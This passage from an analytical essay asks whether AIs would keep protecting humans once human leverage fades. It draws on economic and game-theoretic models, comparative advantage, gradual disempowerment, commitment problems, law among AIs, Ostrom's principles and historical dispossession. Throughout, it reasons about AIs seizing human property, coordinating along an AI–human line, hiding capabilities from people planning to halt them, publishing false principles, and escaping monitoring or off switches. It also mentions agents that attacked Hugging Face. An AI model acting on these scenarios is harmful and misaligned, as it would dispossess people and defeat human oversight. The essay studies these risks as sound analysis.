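which means that fewer than a third of the farms are selfish. At 20% selfish, an enforcer has an average of 0.4 to spend on growth and a selfish farm 0.2. At 40%, the enforcer has 0.3 and the selfish farm 0.4, and the enforcers begin to disappear.

Enforcers can therefore drive out a few selfish newcomers, but if farms occasionally change type by chance, the selfish share will eventually pass one third. Selfish farms are harder to dislodge, because enforcers would have to reach two thirds before they began to win. With only ten farms and very rare changes, Chassang's formula implies that enforcers would prevail about 0.2% of the time in the long run, or about 28% if they gave away 10% of their beer instead of half. AIs that protect people are much more likely to last if doing so takes few of their resources.

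The pragmatic enforcers try to escape this trap. In the mathematical version, they give nothing and trade with anyone while they are a minority, so they grow as fast as selfish farms. They start to share and enforce only once they have a large enough majority. Under certain conditions, they prevail at least half the time. In the simulation, they gave more than the others throughout, though their giving still declined.

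The simulation probably makes enforcement look easier than it would be, since every farm could read its partner's real principles. A misaligned AI could publish one set of principles and follow another. The farms were also small and needed trading partners, so being shut out of trade hurt them. An AI with its own power stations and chip factories could ignore a boycott. But Chassang also made farms die and rules change unusually fast to save money. A slower world would give people more time to notice the drift and correct it.

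Pragmatic enforcement also has a drawback that the totals don't show. An AI that stops supporting people whenever its side is weak may survive to support them later, but people who depend on it for food cannot wait until its side has a majority again.

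## Whether humans would keep anything the AIs need

Even if AIs held one another back for decades, this would protect humans only if the AIs also preserved human lives and interests. Some AIs might do so because they care about people. The others would need a different reason, and the most obvious is that people have leverage over them.

### When taking pays better than trading

Consider an AI that doesn't care about people and is strong enough to take what they own. It gains by doing so if

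value of the property − cost of taking it > value of continued dealings.

Suppose the AI values people's land, factories and power stations at 100, would lose 60 in taking them, and would gain 50 over time by trading with people. Seizing them would bring a net gain of only 40, so the AI does better to trade.

Once AIs do most of the work, people have less to sell, so AIs gain less from trading with them. Research by AIs finds new uses for land and energy, which makes human property worth more to them. When AIs also run the computer networks, drones and factories that people rely on for defence, taking that property costs less. If the property is now worth 150 to an AI and costs 10 to take, the AI gains 140 by seizing it, compared with 5 from trade.

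Other AIs can make an AI more or less likely to take people's property. Taking it is harder if a rival would fight on people's behalf, but an AI has more reason to seize the property first if a rival also wants it. Fazal explained the deaths of buffer states in much the same way.

Being needed does not guarantee good treatment either. Slave owners depended on the work of enslaved people and used force to stop them from refusing to do it. An AI that needed human work might keep people alive but not free, so people would have leverage only as long as they could refuse to work.

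Partners that are no longer needed often fare badly. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives examples from farming and biology. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, which supply energy in most complex cells, after it acquired a chemical pathway that made them unnecessary.

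### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on wages

AIs that are better than people at every job might still hire people. In an example from *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer hires the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 of legal work. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage in tax returns, because the accountant gives up less than the lawyer by doing them.

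The economics writer Noah Smith applied this idea to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay on his blog Noahpinion. Computing power is limited, so if AIs can use it for extremely valuable work, it may be profitable to leave other jobs to people.

The argument shows that trade can continue, but not that people could live on what they earn. Nobody will pay a person more for a task than it costs to have an AI do it equally well. For example, if a robot can check server racks for $0.40 each, including chips, electricity and wear, a technician who can check 20 a day can earn at most $8 a day. If food and shelter cost $15 a day, the technician cannot survive on that job, however many racks need checking.

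But the robot's cost depends on what else its computing power could be used for. If AIs found uses for chips so valuable that a check by robot cost $20, the technician could earn up to $400 a day. The ceiling on wages could therefore be far above today's pay or far below subsistence, depending largely on whether demand for computing power grows faster than supply.

*On comparative advantage and AGI* makes a similar point with horses. People still keep some for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. No economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or a minimum level of pay. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, notes that average wages rose through two centuries of automation, which is why most economists are optimistic. But earlier machines took over only some tasks, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do them all.

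High wages today may be weak evidence that people will keep their economic leverage. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as a set of tasks that need different amounts of computing power to automate. In this model, wages stay high as long as automation is below a threshold, because labour is still scarce compared with machines. Beyond that threshold, wages can fall even though people still do some tasks that machines don't.

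### The case for lasting trade

Salib and Goldstein think trade could keep humans and AIs at peace long after AIs surpass people at most tasks, if the law lets AIs make contracts. In their model, a side that attacks while the other is peaceful gets a payoff of 5,000, and the game ends. Each peaceful exchange gives a side 3, so after 1,667 exchanges it has gained more from trading than it would have from attacking.

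The model leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only of a very patient AI. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the attack. The numbers are illustrative, and an AI that traded constantly might be patient enough. But an AI that expects people to have nothing left to sell in five years will compare an attack with only five years of trade.

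Fear could also start a war in this model, even though trade makes peace the best outcome for both sides. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade, so peace requires each side to trust the other not to attack.

Salib and Goldstein give several reasons why people might still have something to sell. Training data for some tasks may be hard to get, and robots may remain clumsier than human hands at delicate work. AIs trained on human writing might even prefer people to do certain jobs, though Salib and Goldstein call this speculative. And as AI makes most goods cheap, a larger share of spending may go to the few services that still need people. As farming and manufacturing grew more efficient, their shares of the economy shrank in a similar way.

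They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. In one randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But in all these cases both sides had something to sell, and it is harder to say whether AIs would leave people alone if those people had nothing to sell.

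Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the argument's biggest weakness, which is that comparative advantage helps people only if AIs are short of something that people don't use up. An AI short of chips can hire people and pay them in food, electricity or medicine, but one short of energy has a reason to seize the world's power stations and "let humans starve in the dark". Smith makes the same exception.

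A shortage of chips would favour human workers, but it might not last, because AIs could respond by building more chip factories. Those factories and the data centres they supply would need energy, land and water, which people also need.

### How much leverage would be enough

Mohseni models both kinds of leverage together. An AI that does not care about people will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI only if

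dependence + cost of conflict > share people need.

Dependence is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human cooperation. The cost of conflict is the fraction that people could destroy if bargaining failed. The share people need is the fraction of all resources that would let them live as well as they did before AI.

If an AI would lose 30% of its output without people, and people could destroy another 10%, their leverage is 40%, which is enough to secure the 25% of all resources they need. Later, the AI might lose only 5% without people, and people might be able to destroy only 2%. Better technology might also let people live as well as before on 10% of resources, but their leverage would then be only 7%, so the AI would not agree to leave them that 10%.

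As economic output grows, people's threat to fight back weakens even if they can do as much damage as before. A trillion dollars of damage is 10% of an output of ten trillion, but only 0.1% of an output of a thousand trillion.

Even an AI that depended heavily on people might not pay them well. If it has most of the bargaining power, it will give them just enough to keep them working, which could be less than they had before AI. If several AIs wanted the same workers, competition would raise wages to the full value of what the workers add. But if people add nothing, competition cannot help them, however many AIs there are. People could therefore lose their bargaining power even with every bidder still present, unlike the Haudenosaunee, who lost theirs when a bidder left.

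Humans could also undercut one another. In Mohseni's model, if AIs can get what they need from any of several similar groups of people, each group ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal.

An AI that does not need people might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without using anything of theirs. But it could harm them without violence by outbidding them for land and electricity. An AI with limited aims would have less reason to do this than one that could always use more resources.

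Mohseni assumes that as AIs become more capable, they will depend less on people. The model does not prove this, and AIs might go on needing people if new jobs for humans keep appearing.

### How far AI has replaced people

Early evidence suggested that AI was changing jobs slowly. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Danish workers in eleven occupations where chatbots seemed especially useful, and found no significant effect on pay or working hours in any of them by the end of 2024. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found one exception in American payroll records. Employment among workers in their early twenties had fallen by more than a tenth in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs.

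AI models have become much more capable since then, so the Danish results are better evidence of how slowly employers reorganise work than of what AIs could do. AI developers, for example, have reorganised their work much more than most employers have.

Lost jobs are also a poor measure of people's leverage over AIs. AIs could replace every accountant and still depend on the people who mine metals, run chip factories and repair power lines, or they could leave most people employed as carers and waiters and need none of them. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of what AIs rely on, such as labour, chips and power, still requires people. By that measure, people had great leverage in late 2026, because AIs could not have kept their own hardware running for long without them. Salib and Goldstein think people are still far better than AIs at handling complicated physical objects, though they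 don't expect this to last very long.

This leverage would be hard to use, however. Millions of people in rival countries would have to act together, and many of them would lose their income. As hospitals, banks and food suppliers come to rely on AI, switching it off would also hurt people more, so human leverage can shrink even before AIs learn to repair their own power lines.

### States that no longer need their citizens

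Governments may stop serving their citizens even if no AI tries to take control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states, markets and culture have served people partly because these institutions needed people. Votes and consumer choice give people some direct control, but institutions also depend on human work and thought, and AI could gradually remove that dependence.

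A government has more reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content when it depends on their income tax than when it can fund itself from oil. Mohseni cites the political scientist Michael Ross, who found that oil wealth tends to make states less democratic. Tax revenue from a few AI companies could have a similar effect.

Rulers have also needed soldiers and police to obey them. In early 1917 the Russian government ordered troops in Petrograd to fire on crowds. Many of the troops mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days. Armed drones would not mutiny out of sympathy for the crowd, so a government with enough of them could ignore a protest that would have brought down an earlier government.

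Culture could change for similar reasons. In the past, a group whose beliefs made its members unable to work or raise children tended to shrink or lose out to other groups. If AIs do the work and produce most films, news and conversation, harmful ideas can spread without weakening the economy.

When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. Companies that earn their money through AI can lobby for laws that help them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting what AIs may own or decide, and taxing AI income to support people.

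Institutions also protect people they don't need. Many countries pay pensions to people who will never work or fight again. But pensioners vote, and workers expect to grow old and often have parents who depend on a pension. Pensioners are therefore protected partly by other people who still have leverage and care about them. If nobody had leverage over the AIs, that kind of support would do much less to protect people.

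### Ownership, votes and control of hardware

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, questions whether people would lose their influence if AIs were aligned. They might earn no wages, but some would still own the companies, land and computers. If AIs earned nothing for themselves, all the income would go to human owners, and governments could tax it and share it out. Governments could also tax any income AIs did have.

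The post also points out that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. Aligned AIs could warn them that they were about to lose their power through competition, and such a small group should be able to agree to stop competing. A slow loss of influence would also leave more time to respond than a sudden takeover. The post estimates that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a small elite or misaligned AI taking it.

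This is a strong reply to the claim that institutions alone would disempower everybody. But, as the author acknowledges, it leaves most people dependent on a small group of owners and officials. Savings might not protect everyone else, since a fund that holds shares in today's companies could miss the new ones that come to dominate the economy. The author also grants that ownership, official power and honest advice would all protect people much less if the AIs are misaligned.

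*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal to give AI agents an identity like that of a company, relies on politics to protect people. They would keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and governments could give tax revenue to those who lost their jobs. AIs might also be less likely than people to cut back on work when taxed, since they may not value leisure. But a vote helps only if officials, police and courts act on the result. If AIs do those jobs, people can win an election and still be unable to enforce a law that the AIs reject.

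Control of chips and data centres is more direct. A government that could switch off an AI's hardware could make the AI lose a lot by attacking. Salib and Goldstein mention an automatic system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs if they took over. But such control protects only the people the controller wants to protect. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group that controls what an AI depends on can stay better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI does not care about anyone. The rest of the population needs the AI to care about people at a much earlier stage.

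Personal AI representatives would not solve the problem by themselves, since even a loyal one cannot bargain well for a client who has nothing to offer. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* adds that the people and AIs that pull ahead would be those that started out powerful and acted recklessly. Its author thinks a government or a coalition of aligned AIs would have to ban such behaviour. A commenter was more hopeful, because new technology might let people leave and support themselves in space. Those people would still need permission to take the materials and equipment.

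Public resistance could change all of this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that forecasts of slow disempowerment show society heading for disaster with hardly any opposition. People have fought over new technologies before and sometimes changed their course. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before the AI exists. That would be the best time for one, because strikes and refusals to serve work only while someone still needs workers and soldiers.

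### Promises from the side that is gaining power

People might try to use their leverage now to secure good treatment later, but an AI can promise to share its wealth and then have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon made it central to the study of war in a 1995 article. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the idea to AI.

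War destroys resources, so there is normally some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. If two sides each have a 50% chance of winning everything and war destroys a fifth of it, each can expect 40% from fighting. Any deal that gives each more than 40% is better for both.

A shift in power can make such a deal impossible. Suppose people and an AI are dividing the world's income, worth 1 this year and 1 next year. A war this year would destroy a fifth of the income in both years and give the winner the rest. People have an 80% chance of winning now, so war is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to them. If they wait, their chance falls to 10%.

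The AI could offer them all of this year's income, worth 1. But next year it would need to offer only what they could then expect to get by fighting, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to them, and they do better to attack now.

The AI can expect only 0.32 from the war. Both sides would do better if people got 1.4 over the two years and the AI got 0.6, but people would have to wait until the second year for at least 0.4 of their share, and by then the AI could refuse to hand it over.

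A slower shift is less dangerous. If people's chance of winning fell only from 80% to 70%, they could expect 0.56 from fighting next year, and peace could be worth up to 1.56 to them. Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in ability and AIs that improve themselves, because either might leave people very little time to adjust a deal.

Some compromises change the balance of power between the two sides. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, as do people, relative to the AI, if they let it improve itself. Either concession makes it harder for the side that made it to enforce the rest of the deal. States face the same problem when they bargain over territory that would help its owner win the next war.

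Halting development would preserve people's leverage, but they would have to recognise when to do it. Mohseni points out that if people plan to stop any AI that becomes too capable, even an aligned AI may have a reason to hide what it can do. Competition makes halting harder still, because a country that halts its own AI development loses ground to rivals that continue.

Mohseni recommends that while people can still halt AI development, they build ways to hold AIs to future terms. Later, people would have less bargaining power, and the AI might be able to outwit whoever was supposed to enforce the terms. A promise made now will protect people later only if somebody can still punish the AI for breaking it. Once people are too weak to do that themselves, they will need other AIs to do it.

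## Whether law among AIs would protect people who have lost their power

AIs might keep promises to humans for their own safety. AIs that share a planet need some way to settle disputes without fighting, and law is the main way people have found. If the same law covered humans, people might live safely on what they own even after they had nothing left to sell and could no longer fight back.

### Retiring among robots

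The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in 2009 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Most of his students had told him they wanted future robots to be weak, stupid and easy to kill. Experts at a workshop that month were less hostile, but mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were focusing on the wrong thing. He argued that people who have to emigrate look for a country where they can prosper and nobody robs them, not one whose inhabitants are short and sickly or one chosen by its answers to a survey about values.

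While robots are roughly as capable as people, Hanson wants them to be productive and law-abiding, like good immigrants. Once they are far more capable, he thinks humans will be more like retirees choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to offer and mainly need the locals to respect property. If AIs used the same law with humans as among themselves, Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" in a strange world that others ran.

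People's share of the economy could shrink a great deal without making them poorer. If the economy grew a thousandfold while humans' share of it fell from 100% to 1%, they would have ten times as much as before. But they could not buy ten times as much of everything. In his 2010 Overcoming Bias post *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson grants that richer newcomers can outbid people for things in fixed supply, such as houses with a sea view. Farmland on Earth is also in fixed supply.

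Hanson adds that modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants, but this helps only people who have savings. The World Inequality Report estimated in 2022 that the poorest half of the world's adults owned about 2% of its wealth. Even a law that protected property perfectly would leave billions of people with almost nothing to retire on, unless governments shared out some wealth first.

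In *Chalmers Reply #2*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson later proposed making the protection last by strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, through which older generations save for later or pay younger ones to stay loyal. He argued that once this practice was deeply rooted in law, AIs would hesitate to exclude humans from it, in case other contracts lost their force too. He accepted that this might fail, but thought it easier than proving that no future AI will ever have bad values.

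### Why the strong might defend the weak

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, at first doubted that law could restrain AIs much stronger than people, because an AI that gained little from trading with people would seem to do better by seizing their property. She later came to think that this reasoning applies to one AI facing one person, and that a world with many of each could work differently.

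Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants from everyone else. Coalitions keep forming and breaking up, and the fighting costs all of them. Law can end this if three things hold:

1. Agents that together have most of the power commit themselves in advance to defending whoever comes under attack. The majority is one of power, so it doesn't matter if the victims are weak.
2. Organising a majority to break this commitment is dangerous. The plotters must approach many others, any of whom may report them, and the law punishes those who keep quiet about a plot as well as those who start one.
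3. Agents that rob one minority must fear belonging to the next. A successful robbery makes everyone more willing to join another, and an agent in today's majority may not be in tomorrow's.

The third condition can protect the poor surprisingly well. Suppose humans own 10% of everything and ten equal AIs own 9% each. If the AIs seize the humans' property and share it equally, each will have 10%. But suppose the seizure also creates some chance, for each AI, that the others will later rob it of everything. Leaving aside any profit from later robberies, an AI gains on average only if its chance of being robbed is below 10%. If humans own just 1%, each AI's share rises only from 9.9% to 10%, so that chance must be below 1%. As the humans' share shrinks, a smaller risk of later robbery is enough to deter the AIs from seizing it.

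Grace asks whether law among humans is stable for reasons that would also apply to AIs. Fear of punishment and fear of being the next victim don't depend on kindness. Empathy probably also helps keep the law stable among people, since many would refuse to rob a helpless group even if they could do so safely. AIs without empathy might find it somewhat easier to organise a robbery, but she doubts that this would be the main factor. Conformity could strengthen or weaken the law, because it discourages agents from being the first to break it but makes others follow faster once enough have.

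The number of powerful agents matters more to her argument than how far they surpass humans. If three AIs together have as much power as everyone else, they can plot far more easily than millions could. This is a serious problem if the leading AIs come from a handful of developers. The second condition also depends on agents informing on each other, which current agents do poorly. None of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted a human, although no law or reward encouraged them to.

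### A line that everyone can see

Grace also identifies a weakness in her argument. The fear of being next depends on uncertainty about who will be next. If the victims belong to a group with an obvious boundary, and no similar boundary divides the rest, the robbers can expect the robbing to stop there. In the example with ten AIs, each one's chance of being robbed later falls to zero, and taking even the last 1% from humans becomes profitable.

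An obvious boundary between AIs and humans also makes a robbery easier to organise. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't talk to each other can often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out, now called a Schelling point. If every AI expects the others to side with AIs against humans, they can act together without the risk of recruiting one another. Yudkowsky and Soares object that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's, which in effect means that AIs would coordinate around this boundary.

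Grace would blur the line between humans and AIs. She thinks humans would be safer among a great variety of robots and mixtures of human and machine, with trade and friendship across that line. She also thinks separate laws or legal systems for humans and AIs would be a terrible idea. Hanson similarly advises in Overcoming Bias that humans and robots should live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include some of each, and that the same institutions should keep the peace within each group and between them.

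Many safety proposals, such as off switches, licences for agents and limits on copying, apply to AIs because they are AIs. These measures may be necessary while people can still enforce them, but they also lead AIs to see themselves as one class with a shared grievance. Even without them, the difference between humans and AIs would be hard to hide, since humans need food and air while AIs need chips and electricity.

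### Minorities who lost their rights, and some who kept them

A state can rob one group and keep the law largely intact for everyone else, as Nazi Germany did. In 1933 about half a million Jews lived in Germany, less than 1% of its population. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 took away their citizenship, and a later decree defined who was Jewish mainly by their grandparents' religion. Over the next six years the state made Jews register their property, forced them to sell their businesses, and confiscated what deported Jews had left behind. It then murdered most of the Jews who had remained in Germany. Meanwhile German courts went on enforcing ordinary contracts between other Germans, and most German property owners who expected the state to confiscate only Jewish property were right.

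Germany was a dictatorship by then, but democracies have also suspended the law for one group. In 1942 the United States government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent on the mainland out of their homes and into camps. Most were American citizens, and many lost farms and businesses. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in 1944. The government interned some German and Italian citizens but never attempted a mass removal of German or Italian Americans, who were far more numerous.

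People of Japanese descent in Hawaii lived closer to the fighting than those in California, yet the authorities interned only about 1% of them. They made up more than a third of the population, and the islands' economy could not have managed without their work. This leverage protected them better than citizenship protected Japanese Americans in California. In 1988, Congress passed a law that gave survivors of the camps an apology and $20,000 each.

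A minority can even win in court and still lose its land. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Six years later the American army drove most of the Cherokee west, and thousands died. The federal government justified the removal with a treaty that a small Cherokee faction had signed without the Cherokee government's consent.

Hanson could reply that such violations do wider damage to trade, which should discourage them. Portugal's Inquisition did cause such damage. *AI Rights for Human Safety* quotes the historian Pieter Emmer, who describes how the Inquisition seized the assets of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners who had lent money to an arrested merchant could not get it back, so they became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese. But the harm to trade did not stop the Inquisition, which used the seized wealth to find more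 victims.

England once cancelled one kind of bequest while continuing to honor the others. For centuries people had left land to pay priests to pray for their souls. In 1547 Parliament abolished these endowments, which numbered more than 2,000, and gave the land to the Crown. Parents could still leave their farms to their children, and English contract law did not collapse.

Courts carry out most wills, although the dead have no leverage, because living people want their own wills honoured and heirs can sue. AIs might protect humans for a similar reason. An AI that expects newer models to surpass it has a reason to want a rule that the strong must respect the property of the outdated. This rule would benefit humans if AIs applied it to anyone whom others had surpassed, but not if they applied it only to older AIs.

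Foreigners who cannot vote usually keep their property too. *AI Rights for Human Safety* notes that few governments tax foreign companies or immigrants so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. Hanson's retirees abroad also bring money that the locals want. Neither case shows how a legal system would treat a group that nobody gains from.

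These cases show that the boundary Grace worries about can allow a legal system to keep working while some people are robbed. Because the cases are well known, they can't be used to estimate how often minorities lose their rights.

### Economic rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights earlier, while people still have leverage. AIs could make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harmed them, as companies can. An AI is now its owner's property, so the police and courts would help an owner who wanted to delete or retrain a misaligned one.

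Their model shows the incentives before AIs have rights. Each cell gives the AIs' payoff and then the humans'.

| Before rights | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000.

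A promise not to delete AIs might not be enough to change this. Suppose humans protect AIs from deletion but still make them work. The AIs will accept this only if they get more than the 1,000 they would get from war, and humans will prefer it to leaving AIs alone only if they keep more than 3,000. A division can satisfy both sides if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is only 3,999.

If two sides signed a contract not to attack each other, it would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave nobody to enforce it. Salib made this point to Filan (2025) in *44*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, when he asked, "If all the judges are dead, what court are you going to go to?"

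Courts can, however, enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Without courts, each side does better by cheating. A court can reduce the cheater's payoff to 2 by awarding damages, so that each side does better by keeping the bargain. Over many such bargains, the gains from trade exceed the 5,000 that an attack would bring.

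| After rights | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | Over 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, because fear of an attack could still start a war. At that stage people could take everything the AIs produce, so agreeing to pay the AIs would be a costly and believable sign of good faith.

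Rights would also make AIs easier to punish, because an AI with property and a business has something to lose. The law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and could make them report how they use their computing power. Because a breach might cause no immediate harm, Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much it helped the AI escape human control.

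Their model treats all AIs as one player and all humans as another, so it can't test whether AIs would enforce the law against one another on humans' behalf. The AIs in the model keep the peace because they gain from trading with people, so they have no reason to spare people who have nothing left to trade. The proposal is more useful before people reach that point, when it could help establish the legal habits that Hanson wants AIs to be afraid to break.

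### Copies, and AIs that outgrow the bargain

When Goldstein introduced *AI Rights for Human Safety* on a forum, the commenter Seth Herd asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. Employers could start another copy of an AI, or a version specialised for the job, as soon as there was hardware to run it, whereas they can't create more human workers on demand. Herd thought this would eliminate people's comparative advantage in almost everything, perhaps within ten to thirty years.

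Salib replied that humans might own a tiny share of enormous wealth, much as South Korea grew rich by trading with richer countries. But South Koreans could live on what they earned while they were still poorer than their trading partners. Salib acknowledged that people might be doomed if the cheapest way for AIs to get more energy was to cover the whole Earth in solar panels.

Herd suggested giving rights to the first AIs without extending them to an unlimited number of copies, and perhaps capping how much an AI could own. The law review article also rejects rights for AIs to reproduce, improve themselves, or keep their activities private. Copies complicate any limit on wealth. If an AI reaches its cap and passes the rest of its income to a thousand copies with the same goals, a court has to decide whether to count them all as one owner.

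The other danger is that an AI could use its rights to become too strong for the bargain to hold. Salib and Goldstein grant that rights would make things worse if humans might have defeated an AI early on, but it instead grew rich through trade and attacked once it no longer feared or needed them. They answer that such an AI would attack even without rights, so rights at worst delay the conflict.

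But by delaying, people can lose their best chance of winning. Suppose they have a 50% chance of winning a war now and no chance later. If survival is all that matters, they should choose trade only if the chance of a lasting peace is above 50%. Many developers are trying to build AIs that help improve their successors, so an AI could realistically become too powerful to need the bargain.

Herd also doubted that an AI would respect human property once it no longer had to. A balance of power makes even sociopaths obey the law most of the time, because each person needs others to achieve anything large. In Herd's view, this does not apply to an AI that can copy itself and make itself smarter, since with enough resources it would need nobody's cooperation. Grace's argument could still apply if several such AIs were about equally strong, because each would have to fear the others even if it did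 not need them.

### When AIs change the law legally

AIs that gained political rights might be able to take what people have without breaking the law. Hanson raised a version of this concern in 2009, noting that people who welcome large numbers of immigrants into a democracy might worry that the newcomers could vote away the laws under which they prosper.

A reader of Overcoming Bias gave an extreme example. Oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires, so AIs might prefer an atmosphere without it. Suppose 100 trillion AIs vote to remove it and 10 billion humans vote against. The AIs offer to supply oxygen to everyone alive, but future generations will have to buy it at the market price. The law passes, and it applies equally to everybody. The reader added that hyperinflation could also wipe out people's savings.

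A law like this would give AIs little reason to fear being targeted next, because they don't breathe. It also doesn't mention humans, so a rule against discrimination might not cover it. Salib and Goldstein draw no firm conclusion about whether AIs should vote. Withholding the vote from AIs would make such a law harder to pass, but they might then worry that humans could tax away everything they earned.

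Constitutions can protect some rights from an ordinary majority. Germany's, for example, forbids any amendment that would weaken its commitment to human dignity. A constitution for humans and AIs could require human consent to any change in the air, the water supply or property law. This would work only as long as those who ran the courts and police upheld it, and in this scenario most of them would probably be AIs.

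Grace's idea of law requires more than legality. If politicians voted to permit stealing from one group, she would call this breaking the law. The powerful majority would have to recognise such a vote as an attack and resist it, which is harder than defending someone from an obvious robbery. Some AIs might see the oxygen law as murder and others as an environmental rule with generous compensation, and they would hesitate to act if they weren't sure how many others agreed.

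### Ostrom's rules and the problem of enforcement

Polycentric governance, which Leibo and colleagues favour, has no single lawmaker whom AIs could outvote or capture. Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can govern themselves in this way for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared villages that had preserved shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems with others that had failed. The lasting arrangements generally followed eight principles:

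1. Clear boundaries determine who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users must contribute is in proportion to what they get.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and either answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
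6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments respect the users' right to organise.
8. In larger systems, local bodies form part of wider ones.

Monitoring and penalties depend most on strength, because someone has to detect breaches and punish the offender. Boundaries are useless if nobody can keep intruders out, and quick hearings help only if the loser obeys the ruling. A right to help change the rules means little if the strongest users can ignore the result. The communities in Ostrom's study also needed restraint from governments that could easily have overruled them. Only fitting the rules to local conditions and organizing local and wider bodies are mainly matters of good design.

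In the Swiss village of Törbel, each family could send to the summer pasture only as many cows as it could feed through the winter. An official fined those who sent more and kept half of each fine. A villager could do this job because cows are easy to count and offenders were neighbours. A person would find it much harder to learn what a superhuman AI was planning or how many copies of itself it was running. People could still watch for things that are hard to hide, such as large data centres and the electricity they use.

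Poor monitoring makes heavy penalties necessary. If monitors catch one breach in twenty, then to deter a breach, the fine must be more than twenty times what the offender gains from it. Small first penalties, which worked well among neighbours, would then hardly deter anyone. The fine also works only if the AI can't refuse to pay it, and that becomes harder to ensure as the fine grows.

Humans could use weaker AIs they trusted as monitors, but those might miss what a stronger AI was doing or be unable to stop it. Strong AIs could watch one another, as the villagers did. But neighbours object to a farmer who takes too much water because it leaves less for them, whereas an AI that takes a field from humans may leave the other AIs no worse off. They would probably watch for theft of one another's chips far more carefully than for theft of human farmland, unless some of them cared about people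 or feared the precedent.

Humans might also fall outside the community that the rules protect. In 1483 Törbel barred outsiders who acquired land in the village from using its common pasture or cutting its timber. The arrangement lasted for centuries partly because it kept people out. AIs could follow Ostrom's principles in sharing sunlight and land among themselves while treating humans as outsiders.

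Institutions already find it hard to hold groups of agents to account. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, point out that laws and norms deal with individuals or organisations, and ask how these should apply to a swarm of agents. The philosopher Christian List, whom they interview, helped develop the idea that a collective such as a company or a state can be an agent with its own goals. A court that treated a swarm this way could make it a defendant, but would still need a way to penalise it.

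A person who authorises an agent to make a deal is bound by it. But even when every agent has an owner, thousands of agents dealing with one another can settle on common prices and standard terms that no person chose, as the physicist Andrea Baronchelli describes in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026). The paper reports that groups of language model agents can develop a strong shared preference for one convention even if no agent shows that preference alone, so an inspector who checked every agent separately would miss it.

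People may not notice that they have lost out. Baronchelli describes a week-long market that Anthropic ran for 69 employees, in which Claude agents bought and sold their belongings. In two simulated runs, a stronger model sold the same broken bicycle for $65 and a weaker one for $38. People with weaker agents rated their deals about as fair as people with stronger agents did, since they couldn't see what a stronger agent would have got for them.

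Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He asks whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced could reach anyone "with the authority to put it right". Suppose agents on five platforms come to reject loan applications that people write themselves. An applicant complains to one platform, which corrects its agents, but the other four still reject the application. Baronchelli would divide powers among several institutions, as markets do, instead of giving them all to one sovereign.

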